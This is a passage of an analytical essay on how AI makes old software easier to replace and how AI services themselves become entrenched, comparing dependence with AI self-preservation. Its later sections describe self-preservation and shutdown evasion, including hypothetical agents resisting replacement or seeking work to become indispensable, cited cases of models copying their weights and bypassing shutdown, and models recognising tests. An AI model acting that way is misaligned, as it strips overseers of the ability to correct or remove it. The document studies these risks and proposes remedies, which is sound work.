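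Gartner's figure is also less alarming than it sounds, because most of the few finished projects in GAO's review of modernisation grants also missed their savings targets. To show that faith in AI was to blame, someone would have to compare the 2026 projects with similar ones that didn't rely on AI.

A project that misses its benefits may also do far less damage than one that disrupts payroll. Suppose 70 percent of projects produce a working system that saves nothing, and the rest succeed fully, saving 120 million each. The average project then loses 24 million if it costs 60 million to build, but gains 16 million if it costs 20 million. Gartner could therefore be right about the 70 percent while many of the projects were still worth trying.

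### Does AI make failure less likely?

Cheaper building helps even if the risk of failure stays the same, but the risk matters more. In the example, lowering it by 18 percentage points is worth as much as cutting the building cost by 40 million. If AI made managers so confident that they skipped trials and the risk rose by 18 points, the whole benefit of cheaper building would disappear.

Better translation would not have prevented the failures of TSB's migration and Phoenix, where people cut tests and went ahead anyway. AI might have helped indirectly. Skipping tests is harder to justify when they cost less, and a team that can rebuild a program in days has time for several trial migrations. But both organisations already knew how to run the tests they cut.

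Finding unknown dependents is the hardest part of replacement for AI to improve. An AI agent can search an organisation's own code for every program that reads a payroll file, but it can't search the bank's or the pension fund's code without their permission. It may also find no trace of an analyst who copies figures from a report once a year. Finding these dependents still takes planned outages, phone calls and time. Once somebody has found them, AI should help them adapt their own programs, which would reduce the work that often leads them to ask for delay.

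AI probably lowers the risk of replacing old software most for batch programs such as tax and payroll calculations, where engineers can compare the old and new outputs directly. I expect it to help least where many outside organisations depend on the system.

### Is translated code the next legacy code?

A translation can be as hard to understand as the original. Ruchir Puri, chief scientist at IBM Research, told Fortune (2023) that older translation programs turned spaghetti COBOL into spaghetti Java, which Lin and colleagues note is nicknamed "JOBOL". Puri said that IBM's AI tool writes structured, readable Java. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) gives some independent support for the idea that models can do better. Experienced COBOL developers who tried the paper's specialised model found its code more reliable in structure than that of general-purpose models, but still considered human oversight essential.

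Translating an old system into readable code doesn't remove its quirks. If the new program's output matches the original's byte for byte, it also reproduces the original's mistakes, and its maintainers may not know which behaviours anyone intended. An exact match is safer on the day of the switch for the people and systems that depend on the software, but it carries part of the old problem into the new language.

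Nobody in the organisation may understand the new programs either, which would make them dead in Naur's sense from the first day. Code review may not fix this, since Lin and colleagues cite evidence that human reviewers can miss a substantial share of the bugs in AI-written code.

It is too early to know how costly this will be. The best evidence would compare the cost of changing translated systems several years after the move with the cost of changing systems that people rewrote by hand, but translations made in 2026 are too recent for that. Future models may reduce the problem, because they can read Java at least as well as today's models read COBOL. But they will find it just as hard to explain a rule whose reason nobody recorded.

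An organisation can check for this problem before it deletes the old system. It can ask the staff who will maintain the new program to make a few realistic changes, such as adding a payroll deduction, and to explain which of the program's dependents each change would affect. If they can't, it would be better to find out while people who know the COBOL version are still available.

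## Are AI services becoming hard to withdraw?

While AI makes some old software easier to replace, organisations are building new software on top of AI services. They may come to depend on one particular model, on the provider that runs it, or on having AI at all. An organisation that depends on one model can move to the provider's next one, but one that depends on the provider has to move to a competitor, and one that depends on AI itself would have to go back to doing the work without it.

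### How a program comes to depend on one model

Suppose an insurer uses an AI model to sort customers' letters into urgent and routine. Its programmers write a prompt, the instructions the model receives with each letter. They notice that the model marks nearly every angry letter as urgent, so they add a sentence telling it to ignore tone. They also write tests that check the model's labels on 500 old letters. Without the programmers' knowledge, someone in another department finds the labels in a shared file and starts using the daily number of urgent letters to plan staffing.

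The insurer then moves to a newer model, which already gives less weight to tone. Combined with the extra sentence in the prompt, this makes the model miss some angry letters that are urgent. Several tests fail, although in a few cases the new label is better than the one in the test. If the new model marks 12 percent of letters as urgent and the old one marked 8 percent, the staffing plan will require 50 percent more people.

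In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google called programs like the staffing plan "undeclared consumers". *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) explains that such programs silently use a system's output and can create hidden feedback loops. In the example, extra staff might answer letters faster, so the model would have fewer angry follow-up letters to sort.

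Engineers still have to deal with undeclared consumers, which *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists among the problems that build up in AI systems. This is a case of Hyrum's law, but a model's observable behaviour includes things nobody would think to document, such as how often it chooses each label. With a commercial AI service, a separate provider also decides when the model changes, and it can't see the insurer's prompt, tests or staffing plan.

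### Most models last only a few years

Providers can remove a model despite all this because they don't wait for every user to be ready. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) lists the dates on which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shut down their models. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models, the first of which came out in March 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and scheduled its shutdown for 23 October 2026. Kim also cites trackers' estimates that a model typically lasts 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24.

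Cost is the main reason providers withdraw old models. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic as saying that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in line with their number. A provider offering ten models therefore pays about ten times as much to keep them available as a provider offering one. A browser maker, by contrast, pays very little to keep an old feature like document.all.

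A provider can also enforce a deadline more easily than most owners of old software can. Programmers can keep using an abandoned npm package because they have a copy of it. When a provider shuts down a model, every request to it fails. The exception is an open-weight model, which users can download and run themselves.

OpenAI promises programmers at least six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview. Anthropic promises at least 60 days.

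### What breaks when a model is retired

Kim searched GitHub for changes in which programmers moved an application off a retired model, and found 3,933 that concerned models already shut down. Two researchers then manually checked a sample of 300 changes from the wider search. Only 62 percent were real moves off a retired model, so Kim adjusted the estimates to allow for false matches.

After this correction, about 82 percent of the moves came after the shutdown date. Of the late moves the researchers checked, only 40 percent were repairs to a live application, so Kim's summary goes too far in describing the applications moved late as already failing. Most of the other late moves were planned changes with no mention of a failure, perhaps because nobody was using the application at the time. On these figures, roughly a third of all moves repaired something that had broken.

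Some failures were hard to notice. In about 8 percent of the real moves, the program hid the error from users, for example by showing an apology or an empty result. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

Most of the fixes were small, but they grew with the amount of software around the model:

| What the application does | Share of applications | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
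|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts and uses the answers | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Lets the model use tools or act as an agent | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Looks up documents for the model to use | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a model trained further on the owner's data | 2% | 14 | 693 |

Owners who gave the retired model extra training have the most to redo, because that training does not carry over to the new model and they have to repeat it.

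The small fixes may understate the work of switching models, since few programmers seem to have checked whether the new model worked as well as the old one. Only 8 percent of the changes altered a prompt, and fewer than 5 percent mentioned a set of tests. A model that is better on average can still do worse on particular cases. If the insurer's old model labels 900 of 1,000 letters correctly and the new one labels 920, the new model may have corrected 60 mistakes and made 40 new ones. Anyone who relied on those 40 labels being correct is worse off. Kim cites Xu and Wu (2026), who found that overall scores hide failures like these when companies change commercial models.

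Tursio, a search application for businesses, had to move off one OpenAI model with a year's notice and off another with three months', and its developers had to rework its prompts each time. *Prompt Migration* (2025) analyses what failed under successive models and describes the testbed Tursio's developers built for the next move.

### Does more notice help?

Kim concludes that longer notice goes with fewer late moves. The individual cases are less tidy:

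| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Moves after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Two of the previews had almost the same notice but very different results. The case for long notice depends heavily on the Assistants API, a service for building applications on OpenAI's models. OpenAI shut it down on 26 August 2026, about a month before Kim collected the data. Across all the retirements, 27 percent of late moves came within a month of the shutdown. If the same holds here, most of the late moves hadn't happened yet, and the final share of late moves would be nearer 37 percent than 14. That is still the lowest in the table, but moving off this service also meant rewriting code, which may have led people to plan ahead.

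Kim found little sign that frequent retirements keep programmers in practice in the way that Google's planned outages of its lock service do. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73 percent of the moves were late the first time, and the share was the same afterwards. Fixes for later retirements did arrive sooner, a median of 22 days after shutdown instead of 45.

These are all open-source projects, and many may be hobbies. A company with paying customers would presumably be more careful. The data also leave out applications whose owners never moved them, so they can't show how many stopped working for good.

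### GPT-4o

A model may be harder to retire when people are attached to it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. So many paying customers objected that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model only for paying subscribers.

OpenAI reported that some subscribers wanted more time to change over and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth, so the objections had little to do with broken software. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes that style as complacent and people-pleasing, and notes that some users had grown attached to it.

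On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*. This time the company went ahead, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, had improved in the ways people had asked for. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March.

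The 0.1 percent figure makes the remaining demand for GPT-4o look smaller than it was. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App*, an unsigned web article, puts it at roughly 800,000 people, which would be right if the percentage refers to 800 million users. Most of those users couldn't choose GPT-4o, because it was open only to subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, the 800,000 would make up 2 percent of subscribers, which is still a small minority.

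The protest delayed the removal by about six months, and OpenAI used the time to build a closer substitute. Chrome's engineers had to do much the same before they could retire WebSQL. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice but let programs keep calling GPT-4o through its API for the time being. It also lets organisations whose work relies on older models turn on access to some of them for a limited period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

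### Anthropic's retired models

Anthropic has tried to make retirement reversible. In November 2025 it committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and keep a report of the interview. In a trial run with Claude Sonnet 3.6, quoted in *Anthropic Model Depreciation Process* (Kellogg, 2025), the model's answers about its retirement were broadly neutral and included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users who valued a particular model.

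Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Paying users can still use it, however, and Anthropic publishes a weekly newsletter of the model's essays. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* gives the company's reasons as user demand, safety, and uncertainty about whether AI models have moral status.

Opus 3 is an exception so far. Anthropic shut down Claude 3 Haiku in April 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in June, each after about two months' notice. The company says on its help page *Model deprecations* that it hopes to make past models public again at some point.

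Keeping the weights lets Anthropic restore a model if its retirement goes badly, whereas TSB could not return to its old system after its migration weekend. It helps much less when a customer's program needs the old model now, since only Anthropic can run it.

### The Defense Department's order to drop Claude

The hardest test so far came when the US Defense Department had to leave Anthropic altogether. The two had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Claude was the first AI model on the department's classified networks and, until early 2026, the only language model publicly known to run there, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*.

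Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026. The next day Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced a ban and allowed six months to move the work to another provider.

Officials knew that replacing Claude would be difficult. One had conceded that rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). A source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude on the classified networks, told Scientific American that changing the model itself was simple, but the difficulty lay in what people had built around it.

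Palantir's Maven, a system for analysing intelligence and selecting targets, used many prompts and automated workflows made with Anthropic's coding tool. Air Force Times (2026) reported that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. A contractor's chief executive said certifying a replacement system for military use could take 12 to 18 months. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and some staff went back to using Excel for that work.

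Users had also learned which mistakes Claude tended to make. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, worried that users would keep checking for those mistakes while the new model made different ones.

Some people put off the change, hoping they would never have to make it. The head of technology at one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Waiting had value because the agency would have lost some of the work it had already done if it had moved quickly and the ban had then ended.

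Contractors first had to find out where they used Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) pointed out that a firm might rely on Anthropic without knowing it, because software companies often build on one another's products. Contractors also passed the order down the supply chain. In *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), for example, General Atomics told its suppliers to review their orders and comply.

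The deadline moved from late August to 2 September and then to 29 September, because the department issued a second memo that restarted the 180-day period. The department allowed exemptions only for critical work with no workable alternative, and only its chief information officer could grant them, according to CBS News.

Emil Michael, the official in charge of the dispute, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by 10 September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying that Maven had moved months earlier and that the department was on track to finish by the end of the month. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had every reason to say the change had gone well. It is unclear what the 90 percent measures or what the move cost. But if his account is roughly right, the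 department replaced a deeply embedded provider in about seven months, much faster than the certification estimate suggested.

On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the ban by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had argued that there was no hidden switch to turn Claude off. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". A customer who wants an up-to-date model therefore has to keep trusting the provider that trains it.

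### One model, one provider or AI as such

There is good evidence that people depend on single models, but most of it shows dependence that is easy to undo. Programmers often leave a particular model's name in their code until after its shutdown date, but the fix typically takes only a few lines. Providers still retire models on schedule. Even GPT-4o, which had unusually devoted users, lasted only six months after its first removal.

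Dependence on a provider seems stronger. Kim's data include the new model's name for 2,236 of the moves. Only 8 percent of these were to a different provider, and in another 16 percent, people added a second provider and kept the first. People whose application had broken were no more likely to leave than others.

This could mean that the users were locked in, or that the provider's next model was good and the easiest to adopt. Nobody asked the users whether they would make the same choice if they were starting afresh. Kim also counted only moves that followed a retirement. A company that switched because a rival released a better model wouldn't appear in the data, so 8 percent is probably a poor guide to how often customers switch overall.

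The Defense Department's move is better evidence that a customer can leave, because the department had more built around Claude than most companies would and still moved within months. But it had advantages that an ordinary company lacks. Its leaders could order everyone to move at once, and OpenAI signed a deal for the classified networks within hours of the ban. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported that generals were also calling smaller suppliers. A company would have a much harder time leaving a provider that had no close rival.

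Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the department now wanted several. This should make any one provider easier to drop, but it does not reduce reliance on AI in general, and may increase it as more staff get tools that suit them. One official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

It is much less clear whether organisations now depend on AI in general, because in all these withdrawals the users had another model to move to. The staff who returned to Excel show that people could still do some of the work by hand in March 2026. That may not last. Suppose an office of ten clerks adopts AI and does not replace eight who leave over the following years. If the AI then became unavailable, the remaining two could do a fifth of the old workload until the office hired and trained others, which would take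 months.

An organisation could measure how hard its AI tools would be to withdraw by running planned outages like Google's, switching off all the tools and recording which work stopped and which only slowed down.

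## How does entrenchment by dependence compare with self-preservation as a model for AI?

A planned outage would not show whether any of an organisation's AI tools would act to prevent its own permanent removal. Research on losing control of AI has focused on that possibility, and the argument for it applies even if nobody needs the system.

### Why an AI agent might preserve itself

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the thesis of instrumental convergence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, based on the observation that some subgoals would help an agent reach almost any final goal. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, lists the ones Bostrom considered: self-preservation, keeping the same goals, gaining intelligence, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Self-preservation is included because an agent with a goal for the future is usually more likely to achieve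 it if the agent still exists to work on it. This argument doesn't require the agent to fear death or have a built-in urge to survive.

Suppose an AI agent runs a warehouse, and its only goal is to keep the shelves full for the next ten years. It estimates a 90 percent chance of achieving this if it stays on, but only 60 percent if the owner replaces it with a system that prioritizes low costs. That difference of 30 percentage points gives the agent a reason to avoid replacement if it has an effective way to do so.

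Turner and colleagues proved a formal version of part of this argument in 2021. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) summarises the theorem and the criticisms of it. Suppose, for example, that an agent that shuts down can reach only one outcome, while an agent that stays on can choose among three others. If we assign values to the four outcomes at random, the best one is among the three in 75 percent of cases, so most goals favour staying on. With 99 outcomes open to an agent that stays on, the figure is 99 percent.

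Critics such as Thorstad and Tarsney object that the result comes from choosing goals at random. Developers instead train a model towards particular behaviour, which can include accepting shutdown. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about the goals that real training produces.

Experiments give more direct but limited evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape control. It rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. The positive results came from a few studies or narrow experiments, and none of the 19 studies scored well on resemblance to real use. The studies also covered models released up to mid-2025, which are far less capable than today's.

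*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) collects documented cases, including models that copied their weights to other servers and models that bypassed a shutdown mechanism to continue a task. The second kind of case is weaker evidence of a lasting drive for self-preservation, because the model may have avoided shutdown only to finish its task.

### Drexler's bounded services

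Drexler accepts the thesis but argues that people apply it too widely, because it holds for goals of indefinite scope and duration, whereas most practical tasks have an end. His example is Google's translation system, whose only goal is to translate the sentence it has received. If the warehouse agent's task were only to order tomorrow's stock, replacing it after the order had gone out would not affect its goal, so it would gain nothing by staying in operation.

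Drexler argues that greater intelligence doesn't change this. He relies on another of Bostrom's ideas, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A highly intelligent system can therefore have a small goal, and developers who optimise it for that goal will tend to remove long-term planning as a waste of resources. Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many such services, including services that develop new ones.

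How reassuring this is depends on what customers buy. Many want a system that looks after their servers or supply chain for years, and an agent with that job has a reason to keep running that long. Developers could divide the job into daily tasks, but customers may prefer an agent that plans ahead. Drexler did not claim that bounded services would be the only kind of AI, and he warned that they could make dangerous agents easier to build.

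Drexler also noticed that a whole economy of bounded services would show tendencies much like Bostrom's subgoals. He called these tropisms, the word biologists use for a plant's growth towards light. Services acquire resources because customers pay to use them. Software avoids being discarded mainly by being useful, and by not disrupting its own operation. He compared calling these tendencies a "will" to saying that an ecosystem or an economy has one.

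Usefulness is only part of the explanation, because organisations also keep software that is hard to leave. Suppose they start with 1,000 equally useful AI services, half of them easy to leave and half hard. Each year they drop 20 percent of the remaining easy ones and 5 percent of the remaining hard ones. After ten years, about 54 easy ones and 299 hard ones remain, so the hard-to-leave services make up 85 percent of the total, although none of them did anything to stay. Unlike state payroll systems, AI services compete in large numbers, so there are many for this kind of selection to act on.

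### Hard to unplug without resisting

Officials at the British foreign ministry asked Oliver Sourbut whether people could simply unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. His answer, in *Can't we just unplug it?* (2023), separates what makes a system hard to unplug from any motive it might have to resist.

Dependence is one reason a system can be hard to unplug. Sourbut compares such systems to companies that are "too big to fail", whose failure would do too much damage to everything built on them. The damage makes removal less attractive to whoever is deciding, and gives the people it would harm a reason to oppose it. Sourbut therefore asks who the "we" is in "can't we just unplug it?" For example, a hospital's managers might want to withdraw an AI system that its doctors want to keep, and neither group can speak for the patients.

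Sourbut expected that emotional dependence on AI, and misplaced concern for its welfare, might create as much pressure against unplugging it as economic dependence would. The protests that brought back GPT-4o two years later fit this expectation well.

### What each model predicts

The two models give different answers to several practical questions:

| | Self-preservation | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
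| Who resists removal? | The system | Its dependents, and people who profit from it |
| What happens once there is a good substitute? | The system still resists, unless the substitute has the same goal | Resistance fades as dependents move |
| Does an unused system persist? | Yes, if it can prevent its removal | Only through neglect |
| What are the early signs? | Evading shutdown, copying itself, taking resources without permission | More dependents, untested fallbacks, staff who can no longer do the work |

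The most informative test is to provide a substitute. Suppose a hospital withdraws an AI system that plans nurses' shifts, and has to bring it back within a week. The wards may have been unable to fill their shifts without it, or the system may have sent managers exaggerated warnings about what would happen. If dependence was the cause, the next withdrawal should go smoothly once the wards have another planner that works equally well. Exaggerated warnings that continued despite the substitute would suggest a drive for self-preservation.

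The test has two weaknesses. An agent whose goal is full shifts has little reason to oppose a successor with the same goal, so testers would have to propose one with different priorities. A capable model may also recognise the test and behave well until it ends. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use.

An unused system that stays on may just have been forgotten, like Koomey and Taylor's comatose servers, so its persistence alone is not a sign of a drive for self-preservation. Actions such as finding new users or obtaining computing power that nobody had approved would distinguish an agent with that drive.

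The early signs of dependence and self-preservation also appear in different places. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5, based on behaviour such as deception and unauthorised resource acquisition. California's payroll system would always stay at level 0, although the state can't pay its workers without it. The same AI model may be easy to replace in one office and almost impossible to replace in another, so detecting dependence requires examining the offices rather than testing the model's behaviour.

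### Do vendors and users supply the drive?

Human motives contribute to entrenchment by dependence. Vendors want revenue, maintainers want to keep their jobs, and users want to keep tools they like. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes people who know they should take an AI system offline but are unwilling to. They may need it for their income or operations, or they may have staked their reputations on it.

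Vendors can also profit directly from making their products hard to leave. Suppose two vendors offer equally good AI services, and switching between them would cost a customer 250,000. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that is equivalent to 12,500 a year, so the current vendor can charge up to that much more than its rival each year before the customer gains by leaving. With 1,000 such customers, the vendor could collect an extra 12.5 million a year, and any feature that raises the cost of leaving would increase that sum. Customers who foresee this can demand a lower initial price or a contract that makes leaving easier, but many will not know how dependent they will become.

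This objection doesn't show that the software itself has a drive to stay in place, but it does refute the broader claim that nothing is working to keep it there. People and companies have that drive, and anyone who treats a vendor and its product as one system would have to say that the system has it too.

Whether the drive to persist comes from the vendor or from the AI itself matters partly because the two would protect different things. AI companies want to keep their customers rather than any particular model, so they regularly retire their own models. This motive makes the provider hard to leave but often makes an old model easier to remove. An agent trying to preserve itself or its goals would not have this reason to help users move to a newer version.

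People's motives are also easier to change. A law can require vendors to let customers export their data, and an employer can guarantee maintainers new jobs. But motives are not always easy to change. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the Soviet Union as a human creation that escaped its creators' control, because its leaders came to maintain the system mainly for its own sake. The analogy is loose, but it shows that the people who run an institution can have a strong drive to preserve it even if its tools have no drive to persist.

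Training could also put some of the vendor's motive into the software. If a company rewards a chatbot during training when users come back, training will favour whatever replies bring them back, which might include flattery or discouraging remarks about other products as well as good advice. The chatbot would then have a disposition to act in ways that keep it in use, which comes close to a drive, even if it planned nothing and did not know that a company could retire it. Drexler described a related danger in 2019, that competition may favour AI systems that produce "perversely appealing messages".

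### Where AI differs from old software

Some of what makes old software hard to replace applies less to AI. A bank's computer can read a payroll file only if every field is in the expected place, while an instruction in plain English works reasonably well with any capable model. This is partly why most of the programmers in Kim's study could move off a retired model by changing a few lines. Models still differ in ways that matter to somebody, as we would expect from Hyrum's law, but getting a first version working on a new model takes much less effort than replacing old software.

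AI can also do some of the work of moving off an AI system. Agents that translate COBOL can also rewrite an application for another provider's model, so switching costs may continue to fall. This is more help to an organisation that wants to change AI systems than to one that wants to stop using AI, because people would have to take over the work the AI was doing. An agent with long-term goals would also be a poor choice to plan its own replacement.

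On the other hand, many services that look separate may run on one general model. Suppose a company has a main AI tool and a backup, each unavailable on 1 percent of days. If they fail independently, both will be down on the same day about once in 27 years. If both run on the same model, and the model causes all the failures, both will be down three or four days a year. The company might not know that its tools share a model, since the two vendors may not disclose which one they use. Generality can also make replacement easier, because a single rival model could take over all these services, whereas a state needs one new program for payroll and another for taxes.

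The largest difference from old software is that an AI agent could have goals as well as dependents. An agent with a long-term goal might look for more work in order to become harder to remove, since operators hesitate to switch off anything that others need. No payroll program has ever done this. The agent could do it without defying anyone, by volunteering for tasks, doing them well and letting the old methods fall out of use. Drexler's tropism would then have become a strategy, though from outside it would look like excellent service.

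Dependence also makes people slower to act on signs of a drive. Suppose operators suspect that an agent is pursuing a harmful goal, and that it would cause 50 million in damage if they are right and do nothing. If shutting it down costs 1 million, they should do so once they think the chance that they are right is above 2 percent. If wide reliance on the agent raises that cost to 8 million, the threshold rises to 16 percent. Operators who are 10 percent sure would shut the agent down in the first case but leave it running in the second. Both models can therefore describe the same accident, in which an agent misbehaves and people tolerate it because they need it.

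### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of dependence to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system trying to take it. Companies and states would only have to keep replacing people with AI wherever it does the job better or more cheaply.

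Kulveit and colleagues argue that people come to depend on AI, as they do on other software, while institutions stop depending on people. States have had to take some account of their citizens because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need employees and customers. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, other states could become more like this. In terms of generative entrenchment, people are now protected because nearly everything else in society depends on them, and they would lose that protection.

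Competition makes it hard for anyone to opt out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that managers who refuse to rely on AI will lose to managers who rely on it, and that keeping up with AI-run operations will then require still more AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. Skills may decline even earlier. Kulveit and colleagues note that people have less reason to train for a job that they expect AI to take over, which makes it more likely that the job will need AI.

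These are forecasts, and critics dispute several steps. The online critique *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out that people would still own the companies and the computers. If wages disappeared, income would go to those owners, and governments could tax it. That would concentrate power in a few people, which is bad, but it would not disempower everyone. The critique also questions how the heads of states and AI companies could lose control with honest, highly intelligent AI advisers to warn them. It concludes that most convincing versions of the scenario either need AI with the wrong goals or end with a small group in charge. It adds that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI is on our side and decides better than we do.

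One of the paper's authors gave a partial answer in the comments on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*. Even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. Two rivals in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still not reach an agreement. The author was not certain, and thought it depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent.

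The critique's other main point is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. The history of legacy software only partly supports this. Federal agencies were slow to replace the systems on GAO's 2019 list, although the problem was well known and nobody was working to hide it. The comparison is imperfect, because an old tax system never threatened to leave officials without any power, and a threat like that should make them act sooner. But when a problem develops slowly, each decision-maker also has a reason to leave it to the next one.

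Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice what is happening to them, argue about it, organise and fight back, so the future is likely to contain conflicts and reversals. This is a fair criticism of any forecast of smooth decline, but it doesn't rule out entrenchment, and Jedlička includes lock-in among the forces that will shape what happens. People also sometimes organise to keep an AI, as GPT-4o's users did.

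If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the early signs would appear in economic and political statistics. They suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. A company could track the last two for itself.

### Passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls loss of control "passive" when people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, and "active" when the AI system undermines the people in charge. The report noted that researchers had focused more on the active kind. Uuk and colleagues, for example, leave the passive kind out of their review, so their ratings don't cover how likely it is.

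Passive loss of control overlaps with dependence, but the two can occur separately. A state may depend completely on its payroll program while its staff check the results every month and correct mistakes. A company may let an AI system choose its advertisements without anyone understanding the choices, yet still be able to stop using it immediately. An organization is worst off when it has both problems, because it can neither check the system's decisions nor find another way to do its work.

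People can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people's loss of abilities matters more than what AI systems can do. On this view, a town would lose some control over its water supply if its engineers forgot how to run it without AI, even if the AI followed every instruction.

If every form of reliance counts as loss of control, the term also covers reliance on cars and electricity, which most people are glad to have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and there is no clear way to regain it. Dependence meets the second condition only if people could not rebuild what they need in time, which is a matter of degree and varies between systems.

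### Different remedies

If the danger is self-preservation, the remedies apply to the AI system itself. Developers can give it tasks with a clear end, train it to accept shutdown, and prevent it from accessing the means of stopping it. They can also test how it behaves when someone tries to replace it. Uuk and colleagues recommend testing what models do rather than asking them about themselves, and call for more realistic tests.

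If the danger is dependence, the remedies involve changing what people and institutions do rather than changing the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends independent fallback systems, people who retain the necessary expertise, and transitions that organisations have tested in advance. Owners can also use methods that work for other software, such as keeping a list of dependents and holding planned outages. Kulveit and colleagues also propose taxes on AI revenue and laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such limits to be mainly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs a company, the more the company gains by evading it, and a country that adopts limits alone may fall behind those that don't.

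A remedy for either dependence or self-preservation may do nothing about the other. Drexler's bounded tasks are a good defence against self-preservation, but a translation service that stops after every sentence can still become indispensable to an airport. Keeping trained staff makes it easier to do without an AI agent, but won't stop the agent from copying itself elsewhere. Sometimes the remedies conflict. Running a service in several data centres protects whatever depends on it from a failure, but gives operators more copies to find if they need to stop a misbehaving agent.

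### Being able to stop a system and being able to do without it

Suppose a government can halt any AI model within a minute, and 200 hospitals use one model to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs. The model has no goals of its own and never resists shutdown. The government then learns that the model sometimes misses a dangerous combination.

If the hospitals' pharmacists still check some prescriptions by hand, the government can halt the model and accept longer queues for a few weeks. If nobody has checked one by hand for ten years, halting the model would leave patients with unchecked prescriptions or none at all. An official would then probably leave it running, even though the off switch works just as well as in the first case, because a check that misses a few errors is safer than no check.

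Preserving the choice need not be very expensive. If pharmacists checked prescriptions by hand on one working day in twenty, a hospital would give up about 5 percent of the time the model saves. But each hospital has a reason to skip the practice, because doing so would keep its costs below its neighbours' every year until the model failed. A government that wants to be able to use its switch may therefore have to require the practice or pay for it.
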